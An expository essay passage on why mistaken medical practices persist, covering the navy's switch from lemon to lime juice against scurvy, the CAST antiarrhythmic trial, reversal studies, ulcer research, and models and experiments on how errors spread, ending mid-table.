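Malt, a cheaper remedy, had better advocates. As Ulrich Tröhler recounts in the James Lind Library, Captain James Cook sailed for three years in the 1770s with 118 men and lost only one to disease. Cook got fresh vegetables whenever he could and took so many other precautions at once that nobody could tell which had worked. But he gave much of the credit to an infusion of malt and had a low opinion of the rob. The president of the Royal Society agreed about the malt. Lind himself had given it to 130 hospital patients and called it "well adapted" to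 them, which his colleagues could easily have taken for approval.

In 1793 a fleet supplied with lemon juice preserved in alcohol reached Madras without scurvy after nineteen weeks at sea. The physician Gilbert Blane, who had recommended the juice, used this result to persuade the Admiralty to issue it widely from 1795. The naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and only two between 1806 and 1810.

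### How the navy lost the cure

Doctors went on arguing about why the juice worked. In *On the Recent Differences of Opinion as to the Cause of Scurvy* (1847), Anderson responded to a colleague who had cured some patients with milk and credited its casein. Many people thought lemons worked because they were acidic. Lind's trial could have made them doubt this, since vinegar and sulphuric acid had worked much less well than the fruit, but few people were reading him. The James Lind Library's *The strange disappearances of James Lind* finds an apparent gap in citations of his work from 1792 to 1890.

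People could draw the wrong lesson even from success. The Investigator, which went to the Arctic in 1850 with lemon juice on board, had no scurvy for more than two years. An 1859 notice, *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy*, attributed this to such things as a healthy crew, dry decks, flannel underclothes, daily sea-bathing and cheerfulness.

In 1860 the navy began to replace Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, mainly to buy from British plantations. The essay on scurvy at Idle Words (2010) explains why this seemed safe. People used "lemon" and "lime" loosely for both fruits, and sailors had long called their lemon juice "lime juice". Limes were also more acidic, so anyone who thought acid worked against scurvy would have expected them to be more effective.

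In *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918), Chick, Hume and colleagues compared the two juices in animals. Fresh lime juice was about a quarter as potent as fresh lemon juice, and preserved lime juice was useless. The navy's juice had stood in open tanks and run through copper pipes, and both air and copper destroy vitamin C.

For fifteen years hardly anyone had a chance to notice, because steamships had shortened most voyages and scurvy takes four to eight months to appear on a bad diet. Sailors still took their daily dose, but a crew on a two-month passage would have stayed healthy on lime juice, lemon juice or no juice at all.

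In 1875, George Nares took two ships to the Arctic with lime juice to prevent scurvy. Two men in a sledging party had scurvy within days of leaving the ship, and half the party was ill within five weeks, so they must have been short of vitamin C for months before they set out. Some men who had stayed on board and never missed their lime juice also fell ill. Chick and colleagues contrast this with the voyage of the Investigator, which carried lemon juice. The voyages may have differed in other ways, and other Arctic crews of the 1850s got scurvy despite lemon juice, but the animal experiments also support the conclusion that lemon juice protected better than lime juice.

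Nares's men had good evidence that their juice did not work. Doctors took this as evidence against lemon juice as well, because the two juices shared a name and a supposed active ingredient. In 1900 *The Lime-Juice Ration*, a medical article, asked whether the daily dose was "a mere fetich" and suggested that better sanitation and shorter voyages had ended scurvy in the navy.

The navy had passed on the practice for sixty years without knowing which property of the juice prevented scurvy. Officials could not tell whether a change of supplier would be harmless or fatal, and when the substitute failed, doctors had no reason to suspect the change.

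### Tainted meat

Arctic explorers had also noticed that fresh meat prevents scurvy. Reginald Koettlitz was the doctor on an expedition that spent 1894 to 1897 in Franz Josef Land. The shore party ate polar bear every day and stayed healthy. The ship's crew disliked bear and ate preserved meat. Koettlitz watched each of them swallow his lime juice, but they all showed signs of scurvy and two died. This nearly controlled comparison correctly showed that the fresh meat helped and the lime juice did not.

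Koettlitz concluded that the preserved meat contained a poison. Bacteriologists had recently explained cholera and tuberculosis, and doctors believed that bacteria in decaying meat produced harmful substances called ptomaines. The alternative was that the preserved meat lacked something that bear meat contained. Old meat was both more likely to be tainted and poorer in vitamin C, so the comparison could not separate these explanations, just as Farr's figures could not separate the effect of height from that of water.

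The leader of that expedition, Frederick Jackson, tried to settle the matter by experimenting on monkeys. He and Vaughan Harley fed one group meat from freshly opened tins and another meat from tins that had stood open until they smelled sour. The second group developed what the experimenters took for scurvy, and the first did not. A third group, which ate the sour meat with an apple or banana every day, also fell ill, though less severely. The design was sensible, but the monkeys probably had something else. They had bloody diarrhoea and spongy gums, but the experimenters reported none of the bleeding elsewhere in the body that is typical of scurvy.

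Koettlitz was also the doctor on Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition, aboard the Discovery. *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* (Armston-Sheret, 2024) describes how an inspector in London rejected 165 of the 450 cases of tinned food from one supplier. In Antarctica, a doctor examined every tin before the cook served it. Scurvy still broke out in 1902. Scott had the ship scrubbed and disinfected, and also put the crew on fresh seal meat, and the disease disappeared.

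The outbreak should have cast doubt on the theory, since the doctors had rejected every suspicious tin. But Scott suspected that a trace of poison too small to taste or smell could cause scurvy. No inspection could rule out such a trace, just as none could rule out Galen's invisible pores. He then replaced the tinned meat on his sledges with seal, which he boiled repeatedly to make it lighter. The boiling destroyed the vitamin C, and all three men on his southern journey developed scurvy.

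### Holst and Frölich's guinea pigs

The Norwegian doctors Axel Holst and Theodor Frölich had been studying another disease, beriberi, in pigeons. They switched to guinea pigs, which happen to be among the few mammals that cannot make their own vitamin C. *Experimental Studies Relating to Ship-Beri-Beri and Scurvy* (1907) reports on 65 guinea pigs that lived on grain or bread and water. The animals died after 30 days on average, with loose teeth and fragile bones, and 51 had bled into their muscles or under the skin.

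The grain was sound, so scurvy did not require tainted food. Starvation did not explain it either. Guinea pigs that ate only fresh cabbage or fresh potatoes lost weight and eventually died but did not get scurvy, whereas those fed dried potatoes did. When the experimenters added lemon juice, apples, potatoes or cabbage to the grain, only 4 of 25 animals bled around the ribs. Such bleeding had been almost universal without these additions.

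One small experiment was especially strong evidence against the poison theory. Three guinea pigs ate bread with fresh cabbage, three with cabbage boiled at 100°C, and three with cabbage heated to 110°C. Only the last group developed scurvy, and much later than animals given no cabbage. Strong heat should make food safer if bacteria are to blame, but less safe if it destroys something the animals need.

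Almroth Wright, a prominent British doctor, had theorized that scurvy was an acid poisoning of the blood. Holst and Frölich also tested this theory by giving calcium carbonate to 28 guinea pigs, but it made no difference. They still could not explain why a diet of grain caused scurvy, and the lemon juice had not made their animals live longer, presumably because the diet lacked other nutrients too.

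Four years later, on Scott's last expedition, the surgeon Edward Atkinson gave a lecture favouring Wright's theory. Scott set out for the South Pole with sledging rations that contained no vitamin C. Edward Evans, who led the last party to turn back, nearly died of scurvy. Scott and his companions may have had it too, but the evidence is circumstantial. *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration* (Guly, 2011) finds that most doctors accepted the vitamin explanation by about 1920, while a few held out until chemists isolated vitamin C in 1932.

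### The drugs that steadied the heartbeat

The navy had mistakenly judged juices by their acidity because it is easy to measure and seemed to indicate how well they would work against scurvy. Doctors call a measure used this way a surrogate or proxy. In the 1980s cardiologists relied on a surrogate that looked much better.

Many people who have survived a heart attack have extra heartbeats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Studies had found that patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. A causal link was plausible because a badly timed extra beat can start the chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats very effectively, and doctors could see the improvement on a recording of the patient's heart. The drugs therefore seemed likely to save lives.

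The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this inference from 1987. Its investigators first gave the drugs to everyone, and only patients whose extra beats were suppressed went on to the main trial. Chance then decided who would continue on the drug and who would get a placebo, an identical-looking dummy. Some doctors had objected that it was unethical to withhold the treatment. In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving the two drugs because too many patients were dying. Echt and colleagues published the final figures in 1991, in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, after an average follow-up of ten months:

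| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from abnormal rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. They suppressed the extra beats as intended, but doctors had been wrong to assume that this would improve survival. Extra beats are partly a sign of a scarred heart, and suppressing them does not repair the scar. The drugs also slow the electrical signals that make the heart contract. In damaged muscle, a slowed signal can circle and set off the fatal rhythm the drugs were meant to prevent. The recordings showed the reduction in extra beats but largely did not show this danger.

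As with bloodletting, a single doctor saw too few patients to notice the harm. A cardiologist with 50 such patients would have expected about four deaths in ten months with the drugs and two without. A later analysis of the trial found that patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress tended to survive longer anyway. A doctor who compared the patients whose extra beats were suppressed with those whose weren't would therefore have thought the drugs were saving lives.

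The investigators continued to test a third drug, moricizine, which had looked more promising. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it. Some proxies are reliable. For example, drugs that lower blood pressure do prevent strokes, but researchers had to count strokes to learn this.

### How often trials overturn established treatments

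In *A Decade of Reversal*, Prasad and colleagues (2013) looked for similar cases in every original article that the New England Journal of Medicine published from 2001 to 2010. Of 2,044 articles, 363 tested a practice that doctors already used. By the reviewers' count, 146 of these (40%) found the practice worse or no better than a simpler or older alternative, 138 (38%) supported it, and 79 (22%) were inconclusive. One of the contradicted practices was keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. In a 2002 trial with 180 patients, those whose surgeons only made cuts in the skin did as well as those who had the real operation.

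We can't conclude that 40% of medicine is wrong, because researchers are more likely to test a treatment they already doubt, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results. The reviewers also had to judge which practices were established.

Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, searched just over 3,000 trials and found 396 reversals. About a third involved medicines, and a fifth involved heart and circulatory disease. The reversals make up about 13% of the trials, but this cannot be compared with the 40% in the earlier survey because the total includes trials of new treatments. Haslam and colleagues (2021) searched three cancer journals and found 64 reversals of practices that had been in use for a median of nine years.

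A single trial can establish a mistaken practice. In 2001 a trial in a Belgian intensive care unit found that keeping patients' blood sugar within strict limits reduced deaths in the unit from 8.0% to 4.6%, and many hospitals adopted the method. In 2009 a much larger trial of about 6,100 patients in many hospitals found that 27.5% died within 90 days under strict control and 24.9% under looser control. Differences in the patients and how they were fed may explain part of the disagreement, but the first result did not apply everywhere.

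The old claim also stays in print after a trial contradicts it. *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (Tatsioni and colleagues, 2007) tracked the claim that vitamin E protects the heart, which a large trial contradicted in 2000. Five years later, half of the articles that cited the original studies were still favourable to the claim. A language model trained on those articles would have learned a good deal of outdated advice.

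### Stomach ulcers

Much of the popular story about ulcers is true. In that story, doctors blamed stress and acid, and they ridiculed two Australians who had found the real cause until one of them drank the bacteria to prove it. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found the bacterium now called Helicobacter pylori in patients' stomachs, and in their 1984 report all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had it. An Australian medical society turned down Marshall's summary for its 1983 meeting, though it had room for only 56 of 67 submissions. Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium in 1984.

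He developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, but not an ulcer. This made it more likely that the bacterium caused inflammation rather than settling in stomachs that were already inflamed, but it could not show that the bacterium caused ulcers. Doctors had other reasons for doubt. Many healthy people carry the bacterium, a 1954 study of more than a thousand stomach samples had found no bacteria, and drugs that reduced acid healed ulcers, although the ulcers usually came back.

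Relapse was therefore the outcome to measure. In a trial that Hentschel and colleagues published in 1993, patients with recurrent duodenal ulcers took an acid-reducing drug with either antibiotics or a placebo. Within a year, ulcers returned in 4 of 50 patients who had taken antibiotics and 42 of 49 who had not. In February 1994 an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. The physician Kimball Atwood argued in 2004 that the profession had moved about as fast as the evidence allowed. That seems reasonable, since the official advice came ten years after the first full report but only the year after the best trial.

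It is fairer to say that the Greek doctor John Lykoudis was ignored. He began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, and a disciplinary committee fined him for it. But he never published a controlled trial, so other doctors had only his word that his patients would not have recovered without the drugs.

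## Mathematical models of how errors spread and last

People who hear of a neighbour's remedy usually have no more evidence that it works than the doctors who heard of Lykoudis's had. Researchers have used mathematical models to work out which treatments and beliefs would spread among such people. A model can show that a mechanism would be enough to sustain an error under certain assumptions, but historical evidence is needed to tell whether those assumptions held.

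### Remedies that spread because they fail

*From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* (Tanaka, Kendal and Laland, 2009) models how home treatments spread. It starts from the idea that a sick person who finds a quick cure soon stops using it, so few people see it in use, while someone with a useless remedy may go on using it for months in front of friends and relatives.

In the simplest version, people fall ill once and use a treatment only while they are ill. Each user wins converts at a steady rate until he or she recovers, gives up on the treatment or dies. The average number of converts per user is

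w = a₁ / (m + n + s + t + h)

Here a₁ is the number of converts per year of use. The terms below the line are the yearly rates at which people stop using the treatment: m and n for deaths from other causes and from the disease, s for natural recovery, t for the extra recoveries due to the treatment, and h for giving up. A useless treatment has t = 0, and a harmful one has a negative t. People give up less readily if they are recovering faster, so

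h = r × e^(−a(s + t))

where r is the rate at which people give up on a treatment that prevents recovery altogether, and a controls how steeply the rate falls.

Tanaka and colleagues set a₁ at 12, a at 0.5, r at 40.17 and the two death rates at 0.024 combined. They set s at 6, so that an untreated illness lasts two months on average. For a useless treatment, h is then 2 and the denominator is 8.024, so each user converts 12 / 8.024, or about 1.5, other people. The table compares this with a treatment that halves the recovery rate and one that doubles it. The last column repeats the calculation for less patient people, with r ten times as high.

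| Effect of the treatment | Recoveries per year (s + t) | Rate of giving up (h) | Converts per user | Converts if r is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the recovery rate | 3 | 8.96 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| None | 6 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.46 |
| Doubles the recovery rate | 12 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

With the original value of r, the useless treatment spreads because each user converts more than one other person. The good treatment does no better than the harmful one. Hardly anyone gives up on it, but people recover so fast that they have little time to convert others. If people are less patient, the good treatment does best, although none of the three gains enough converts to spread.

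The good treatment overtakes the useless one when r is a little over three times its original value. At that point, people give up on a useless treatment after about two months, which is as long as the illness usually lasts anyway. If people are much more persistent, harmful treatments gain the most converts in the model. With r at a tenth of its original value, the most successful treatment lengthens the illness from two months to nearly nine.

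Tanaka and colleagues chose r so that a useless treatment would win more converts than any other, so their example shows that this can happen but not how often. Two other changes reverse the result. If people who have recovered keep recommending the treatment at a tenth of the earlier rate, the good treatment wins about 11 converts per user and the useless one about 2. If the illness returns about six months after each recovery, and people again use the treatment only while ill, the figures are about 15 and 2.4. The mechanism therefore works best for an illness that people get once and a treatment that they stop recommending when they are well.

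Luck also affects which remedies survive. A useless remedy whose users each convert 1.5 people on average still dies out about two times in three if it starts with a single inventor, because the first few users may happen to convert nobody. Good remedies can disappear in the same way.

Some of these assumptions fit the history well. Most people with fevers recovered naturally. Observers found it hard to judge a treatment by watching someone else use it because, as Tanaka and colleagues point out, they would have to know whether that person had the same illness and whether he would have recovered anyway. Sailors with scurvy, however, did not recover while they lived on ship's rations. If s is zero and the other values stay the same, a useless remedy gains only 0.3 converts, while one that cures people in two months gains 1.5.

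The model's main assumption, that people copy treatments in proportion to how often they see them, does not fit bloodletting. Doctors learned to bleed patients from teachers and books, which also supplied a theory of why it worked. For most of the history of bloodletting, the most respected doctors recommended it, so prestige may have helped it spread. Tanaka and colleagues doubt that prestige explains the spread of useless treatments, but their reason is that modern doctors have prestige and mostly oppose alternative medicine. The model seems better suited to home remedies and to "firing", the cauterising of lame horses. Horse owners have used firing for thousands of years and still do in many countries, although trials have found that it does not work. Even here, the model has to assume that owners are very persistent, because lame horses seldom recover.

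### Credit for the wrong cure

Sick people often try a second treatment when the first seems slow. If they then get better, they tend to credit the second. *The Cultural Evolution of Medical Technologies* (Hong, 2023) examines how this affects a population over many generations. The idea came partly from fieldwork among the Nuosu of southwest China. Many of them had gone to a hospital before turning to traditional healing, but they praised the healing and mentioned the hospital only when asked.

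In the basic model, all patients know about two treatments and eventually recover. They start with one, wait for a fixed time, and switch if they are still ill. They credit their recovery to the treatment they used last. The next generation asks the previous one what worked and chooses its first treatment accordingly.

Let p be the share of people who start with the better treatment. Let f₁ be the share of them who recover before their patience runs out, and f₂ the corresponding share for people who start with the worse treatment. In each generation, p(1 − f₁) of the population start with the better treatment but end up crediting the worse one, and (1 − p)(1 − f₂) do the opposite. The population stops changing when these two groups are equal, which happens when

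p = (1 − f₂) / (2 − f₁ − f₂)

Suppose recovery takes five days on average with the better treatment and ten with the worse, and both times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two days. The last column shows what happens if people copy the treatments they see others use, regardless of which ones those others credit.

| Patience | Recover in time, better treatment | Recover in time, worse treatment | Start with the better one, copying what others credit | Start with the better one, copying what others use |
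|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 93% | 16% | 93% | 78% |
| 5 days | 50% | 1% | 67% | 59% |
| 2 days | 7% | 0% | 52% | 51% |

If people wait only two days before trying another treatment, almost everyone switches, and a treatment that works twice as fast has hardly any advantage. As more people start with the better treatment, more of its slow recoveries happen after a switch and are credited to the other, so both treatments survive indefinitely.

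Patience can break this pattern. Hong also simulated 500 people who might hear of only one treatment. When recovery times varied little and people waited seven days, a treatment that took five days replaced one that took six if each newcomer asked only three people. If each newcomer asked seven, the slower treatment became very rare but survived. Newcomers who ask more people are more likely to hear of the slower treatment, and will then try it when they get impatient.

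This model fits the 1817 Edinburgh epidemic of relapsing fever well, since doctors tried bleeding last and gave it the credit. It fits less well for doctors who used several treatments at once, as Benjamin Rush did with his purges and bleeding. They had no last treatment to credit, so they credited the whole method. The model also does not cover diseases that killed many patients, since everyone in it recovers.

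### Success by word of mouth

People also form opinions of a treatment from what others say about it, and those opinions can affect how well it seems to work. In *The Population Dynamics of Placebo Effect*, Hong models this as a feedback loop. Newcomers see other people's use of a treatment and their reports of success as evidence that it works. The more strongly newcomers believe in it, the more likely they are to feel better and report success themselves.

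If we leave out one of Hong's terms, for interactions between the drug and the placebo effect, the loop has two equations:

- reported success = b + β × belief
- belief = (u + v × reported success) / (u + v)

Here b is the success rate among people who expect nothing from the treatment, β is the strength of the placebo effect, and u and v are the weights that newcomers give to use and to reported success. If b is 30%, β is 0.2 and u and v are equal, the loop settles with 44% of users reporting success and newcomers 72% confident that the treatment works. If newcomers considered only the reports, both figures would be 37.5%. The excess confidence arises because newcomers give weight to use, which is not evidence that the treatment works when everyone in the population uses it.

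An established treatment benefits from the loop, while a new one starts with nobody believing in it. Hong simulated 200 people, 5% of whom began with a new treatment. The placebo effect always made it harder for a worse treatment to take over, and it often held back better ones too. The placebo effect sometimes helped a moderately better treatment if newcomers asked ten people and gave similar weight to which treatment those people used and how well it had worked. In those cases, people eventually believed in the new treatment more than they had in the old one.

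This mechanism probably explains more about pain than about survival. Hong cites a review that found placebo effects mainly in the pain patients report. Belief may well have made a bled patient feel calmer, but it is a poor explanation for doctors' confidence that bleeding saved people from pneumonia.

Reports can mislead even without a placebo effect, because people are less likely to talk about failures. Suppose a treatment seems to work for 40 patients in 100. All 40 tell their friends, but only 15 of the other 60 do, perhaps because some have died. The friends hear of 40 successes in 55 cases, or 73%. Rush's notebook entry about treating a hundred patients without losing any similarly left out later deaths.

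### Chains of learners with the same bias

In the models so far, people try the treatments themselves, but beliefs about magnets or the anatomy of the heart often passed through many people who never tested them. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed chains of this kind in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* to study how languages change, though the mathematics applies to any belief. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) extended the idea to legends and superstitions in *Iterated Learning*, and a laboratory chain of people behaved as the theory predicted.

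Each learner in the chain starts with a bias, which is the probability they give each possible belief before hearing anything. After hearing a statement from the previous person, the learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each one by how likely the statement would be if that belief were true, then rescales them to add up to one. The learner then picks a belief at random according to these probabilities, so a belief with a probability of 70% is adopted 70% of the time. Finally, the learner makes a statement to the next person.

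Suppose there are two beliefs, one true and one false, and every learner is biased to give the false one a probability of 0.8. Each learner hears one statement, which matches the speaker's belief 90% of the time.

- A learner who hears the true statement gives the false belief a probability of (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 0.31.
- A learner who hears the false statement gives it (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 0.97.

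If the speaker holds the true belief, the learner hears the true statement 90% of the time and the false one 10%. The probability of a switch from true to false is therefore 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 0.97, or about 0.37. If the speaker holds the false belief, the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.09 for a switch from false to true.

Over a long chain, the share of learners with the false belief settles where the switches in each direction balance, as in the model of misattributed cures. That share is 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.09), which is 80% before rounding and exactly equal to the starting bias. It doesn't matter what the first person believed:

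| Position in the chain | Probability of the false belief if the first speaker was right | Probability of the false belief if the first speaker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First speaker | 0% | 100% |
| 1st learner | 37% | 91% |
| 2nd learner | 57% | 86% |
| 3rd learner | 68% | 83% |
| 5th learner | 77% | 81% |
| 10th learner | 80% | 80% |

Griffiths and Kalish proved that this happens for any number of beliefs and any amount of evidence, as long as the chain can get from any belief to any other and does not simply cycle between them. A bias that affects every learner outweighs the one piece of information the first speaker contributes. More reliable statements only slow the process. At 99% reliability, the chain still ends at 80% false, but it takes about eleven learners to get halfway there, compared with about one at 90%.

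The result depends on learners sampling their beliefs. If they instead always adopt the likelier belief, those in the example accept whatever they hear, because a single statement is enough to make the belief it supports the likelier one. One statement in ten is still wrong, so true and false beliefs eventually become equally common in the chain. Under the same rule, if the bias toward the false belief is above 90%, no single statement can overcome it, and every learner, starting with the first, holds the false belief. Nobody knows which rule better describes how physicians or philosophers formed their beliefs.

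The bias can be learned. Griffiths and Kalish treat it as a measure of how much evidence a person needs before adopting a belief, and it can include knowledge from other fields. Humoral theory gave doctors such a bias toward bleeding for centuries. The navy's switch from lemons to limes also gives the model some support, because a bias toward acids made the weaker lime juice seem just as good. But this is only one case, and the navy also had commercial reasons for the switch.

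Other assumptions fit less well. Learners in the model hear only from the person just before them, but a professor in 1490 could read Galen in print. Books keep the original statement available, and one book can give thousands of readers the same error. If the belief in garlic's power over magnets did begin with a misreading of Pliny, faithful copying probably did more than any bias to preserve it. Many people also heard several teachers, and in versions of the model that allow this, the starting bias alone no longer determines the outcome.

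A fixed bias also cannot explain why beliefs disappear for good. Biases changed as people learned new things. Farr found a living poison more plausible after reading Pasteur, and Drakman thinks Swedish doctors stopped bleeding patients because they had come to see the body differently.

### When each learner also observes the world

The chain loses what the first speaker knew because nobody in it gets new evidence about the world. Beppu and Griffiths (2009), in *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, gave each learner some fresh observations and found that these were not enough to make knowledge accumulate, because the outcome also depended on what the learners passed on. Whalen, Maurits and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony*, describe the two cases that Beppu and Griffiths compared.

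If each person in a chain of learners settles on a belief and produces examples that fit it, the next learner cannot tell these from real observations. People far along the chain are then no more accurate than someone who has only observed the world. If each person instead passes on a full set of probabilities, the next learner uses these in place of the starting bias. This is equivalent to handing over every observation anyone in the chain has made, so learners eventually find the truth even if each sees very little.

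Suppose that each learner in the earlier example also makes one observation, which points to the true belief 70% of the time. A learner who makes the observation but hears from no one ends up with the false belief 71% of the time. In a long chain where each learner also hears one statement, the figure is about 74%, so listening to others does not help. If learners instead pass on their full probabilities, the average probability of the false belief falls to about 9% after twenty observations and to less than 1% after fifty.

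Medical writers passed on both conclusions and data. In his usual notes, al-Razi gave his conclusions but no figures that readers could combine with anyone else's. Louis published the details of his cases, so Morabia and Brabin could reanalyse them more than 150 years later and reach conclusions that he had not.

Most of what people tell each other is more than a bare example but less than a full set of probabilities. Whalen and colleagues modelled learners sorting eight blocks into two groups of four. Each learner sees the correct group for a few blocks and hears the previous person's complete answer, but not how sure that person was. In the model, accuracy improves over the first few learners and then levels off. It levels off well short of perfect when the sorting rule is difficult and each learner observes only two blocks. A chain of human volunteers improved in a similar way.

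In *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, Bryson (2010) argues that knowledge can accumulate without people telling each other how plausible different hypotheses are. Otherwise, it would be hard to explain how humans acquired the ability to communicate plausibility in the first place. Bryson accepts that such communication speeds up the process. The results from Whalen and colleagues fit this view, since a single complete answer from each person was enough for some progress.

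Full records can also strengthen an error, because Beppu and Griffiths's result requires observations that favour the truth on average. Doctors who watched only bled patients did not have such observations, because some patients would have recovered anyway. Suppose that each observation in the example points to the true belief 40% of the time, but the learners still assume that it does so 70% of the time. If they pass on their full probabilities, the average probability they give the false belief rises from 80% to about 94% after fifty observations, and it approaches certainty as the chain continues. Doctors who pooled perfect notes on only bled patients could therefore have become more confident in bleeding with every generation.

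## Cross-cultural surveys and experiments with people

Mathematical models of error assume that people copy the treatments they see, give up on slow cures, or lean towards some beliefs before they hear any evidence. To find out how people behave, researchers have searched anthropologists' records from around the world and run experiments in which volunteers retell stories, improve a device or judge a drug. The experimenters know the right answer and, unlike historians of practices such as bloodletting, can control what each person sees.

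### Bloodletting in unrelated cultures

*Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting* (Miton, Claidière and Mercier, 2015) compares three possible explanations for why Europeans kept bleeding patients: Galen and other famous physicians recommended it, it worked, or the idea appeals to human minds everywhere. If the prestige of these physicians were the whole explanation, bleeding should be rare among peoples who had never heard of them.

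The Human Relations Area Files, a large collection of ethnographers' reports, include 60 cultures that used bleeding as a treatment, on every inhabited continent. Related peoples may have inherited the practice from common ancestors, so this count could overstate how often people invented it. But in a sample with only one culture from each of 60 regions of the world, 15 cultures used bleeding, which suggests that people invented it many times.

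The sample controls for common ancestry better than for recent borrowing. Ethnographers often arrived after traders, missionaries and colonial doctors, so some of the 15 cultures may have learned to bleed patients from Europeans, though Greek medicine is unlikely to account for all 15. The other 45 cultures have no reports of bleeding, either because people did not do it or because nobody wrote it down.

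Cultures bled people for different complaints and in different ways, so it is also unlikely that they all kept the practice because it worked. But in all 14 cultures for which the reports mention who did the bleeding, someone other than the patient did it, and in 13 that person had a medical role. Of the 14 cultures with detailed descriptions, ten explicitly spoke of removing bad blood. None is known to have bled people for illnesses blamed on witchcraft, although many cultures explain illness that way.

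Most cultures also bled patients where it hurt, at least sometimes (11 of the 14 with information on this point). Someone with a headache, for example, might get a cut on the forehead. Europe was the only continent where bleeding away from the painful part was more common, and European doctors had elaborate theories about which vein to open. Humoral medicine may therefore explain where Europeans made the cut better than it explains why they bled people at all.

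The survey does not rule out another explanation. People everywhere recover from illness naturally, so bleeding could have seemed to work everywhere even if the idea had no special appeal. An experiment in which nobody is ill can rule this explanation out.

### Stories that turn into bloodletting

Miton and colleagues used transmission chains, in which one person reads a short story and repeats it to a second, who repeats it to a third, and so on. The researchers keep every version, so they can see what each person dropped or changed. In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi (2022) compares transmission chains to the game of broken telephone.

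In three experiments, people in the United States, where bleeding is no longer an ordinary treatment, retold stories. In two of the experiments, stories about bleeding survived longer than stories about some other common therapies. People also often moved a cut made far from the pain to the painful spot, and made the opposite change much less often. Americans who know anything about bloodletting have probably heard of the European kind, so they were not simply returning to a version they knew. The third experiment began with a story about an accidental cut, which could become a story about bloodletting as people retold it.

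These results suggest that a treatment can have an advantage over others before anyone has evidence that it works. If something bad inside the body is causing pain, it seems natural to let it out where it hurts. In the mathematical chains of learners, a shared bias of this kind comes to determine what the learners believe, whatever the first speaker said.

But people can repeat a story without believing it, and a story about cutting someone may survive because it is shocking. The change in the cut's location is better evidence of what people find plausible, because a cut on the arm is about as shocking as one on the forehead. No participant had to decide whether to be bled or saw what happened to a patient, so the experiments don't show whether an appealing idea can survive when people see its results.

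### An appealing mistake with visible results

Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, tested this with 480 people and a computer game. Players fed nine plants in a virtual field with up to 16 nutrients, which cost 2 units if blue, 6 if yellow and 10 if red. The score was

72 + (number of plants fed × a random number from 60 to 100) − cost of the nutrients

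Neither the colour of a nutrient nor extra nutrients on the same plant affected the harvest. Players knew the score was partly random, but nobody told them the formula or the prices.

For half of the players, all the plants were grey. The others saw plants in six colours, which made it tempting to give red nutrients to the red plant and a mixture of red and blue to the purple ones. The formula gives these averages:

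| Solution | Cost | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One blue nutrient for each plant | 18 | 774 |
| Sixteen blue nutrients, with every plant fed | 32 | 760 |
| Nutrients that match or mix to the plant's colour | 98 | 694 |

Each condition had 20 chains of four generations, with three players in each generation. Players had six attempts and then wrote advice for the next generation. Each new player saw the advice and final scores of the previous generation's three players, chose one to learn from, and then saw that player's solution.

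The average score of the solutions that players passed on rose by about 17 points per generation with grey plants and by about 3 points with coloured plants. Chance could easily explain the smaller rise. Chance would produce a difference this large between the two rates about 4% of the time, so the evidence for a real difference is good but not overwhelming. Matching colours was the most common solution with coloured plants, accounting for 38 of the 240 that players passed on. No solution appeared more than seven times with grey plants.

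Players with coloured plants did pay attention to results, choosing the highest scorer to learn from 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the other players. But they experimented less, trying an average of 4.6 different solutions in six attempts, compared with 5.4 for the others, and the advice they received was more alike. Choosing the best of three predecessors does not help much if all three have made the same mistake.

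The random part of the score also made the waste harder to notice. In a single comparison, the colour-matching solution would outscore the best one about 30% of the time, even though it costs more than five times as much. Players with grey plants faced the same randomness and still improved, so randomness can't be the whole explanation. In an earlier version of the game, players could not see their predecessors' scores when they chose whom to learn from, and neither condition showed a clear improvement.

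The players reasonably guessed that the colours in a computer game meant something, and Saral and colleagues acknowledge that video games may have strengthened this expectation. The players' mistake was to keep acting on the guess without testing it enough. The study's result fits the old belief that a plant shaped like a part of the body can heal that part.

### A wheel that got faster without better understanding

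People can also improve a practice without knowing why it works. In an experiment published in 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues asked students in Lille to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of twelve positions, allowing 20,736 arrangements. The wheel is easier to spin when its weights are close to the axle. Extra weight towards the top and front gives it a better start, but moving weights outwards to achieve this makes it harder to spin, so the best design is a compromise.

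Fourteen chains of five students worked on the wheel. Each student had five attempts. All but the first in each chain could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards, students looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Guessing would give 3.3 correct answers on average.

| | First student in the chain | Fifth student in the chain |
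|---|---|---|
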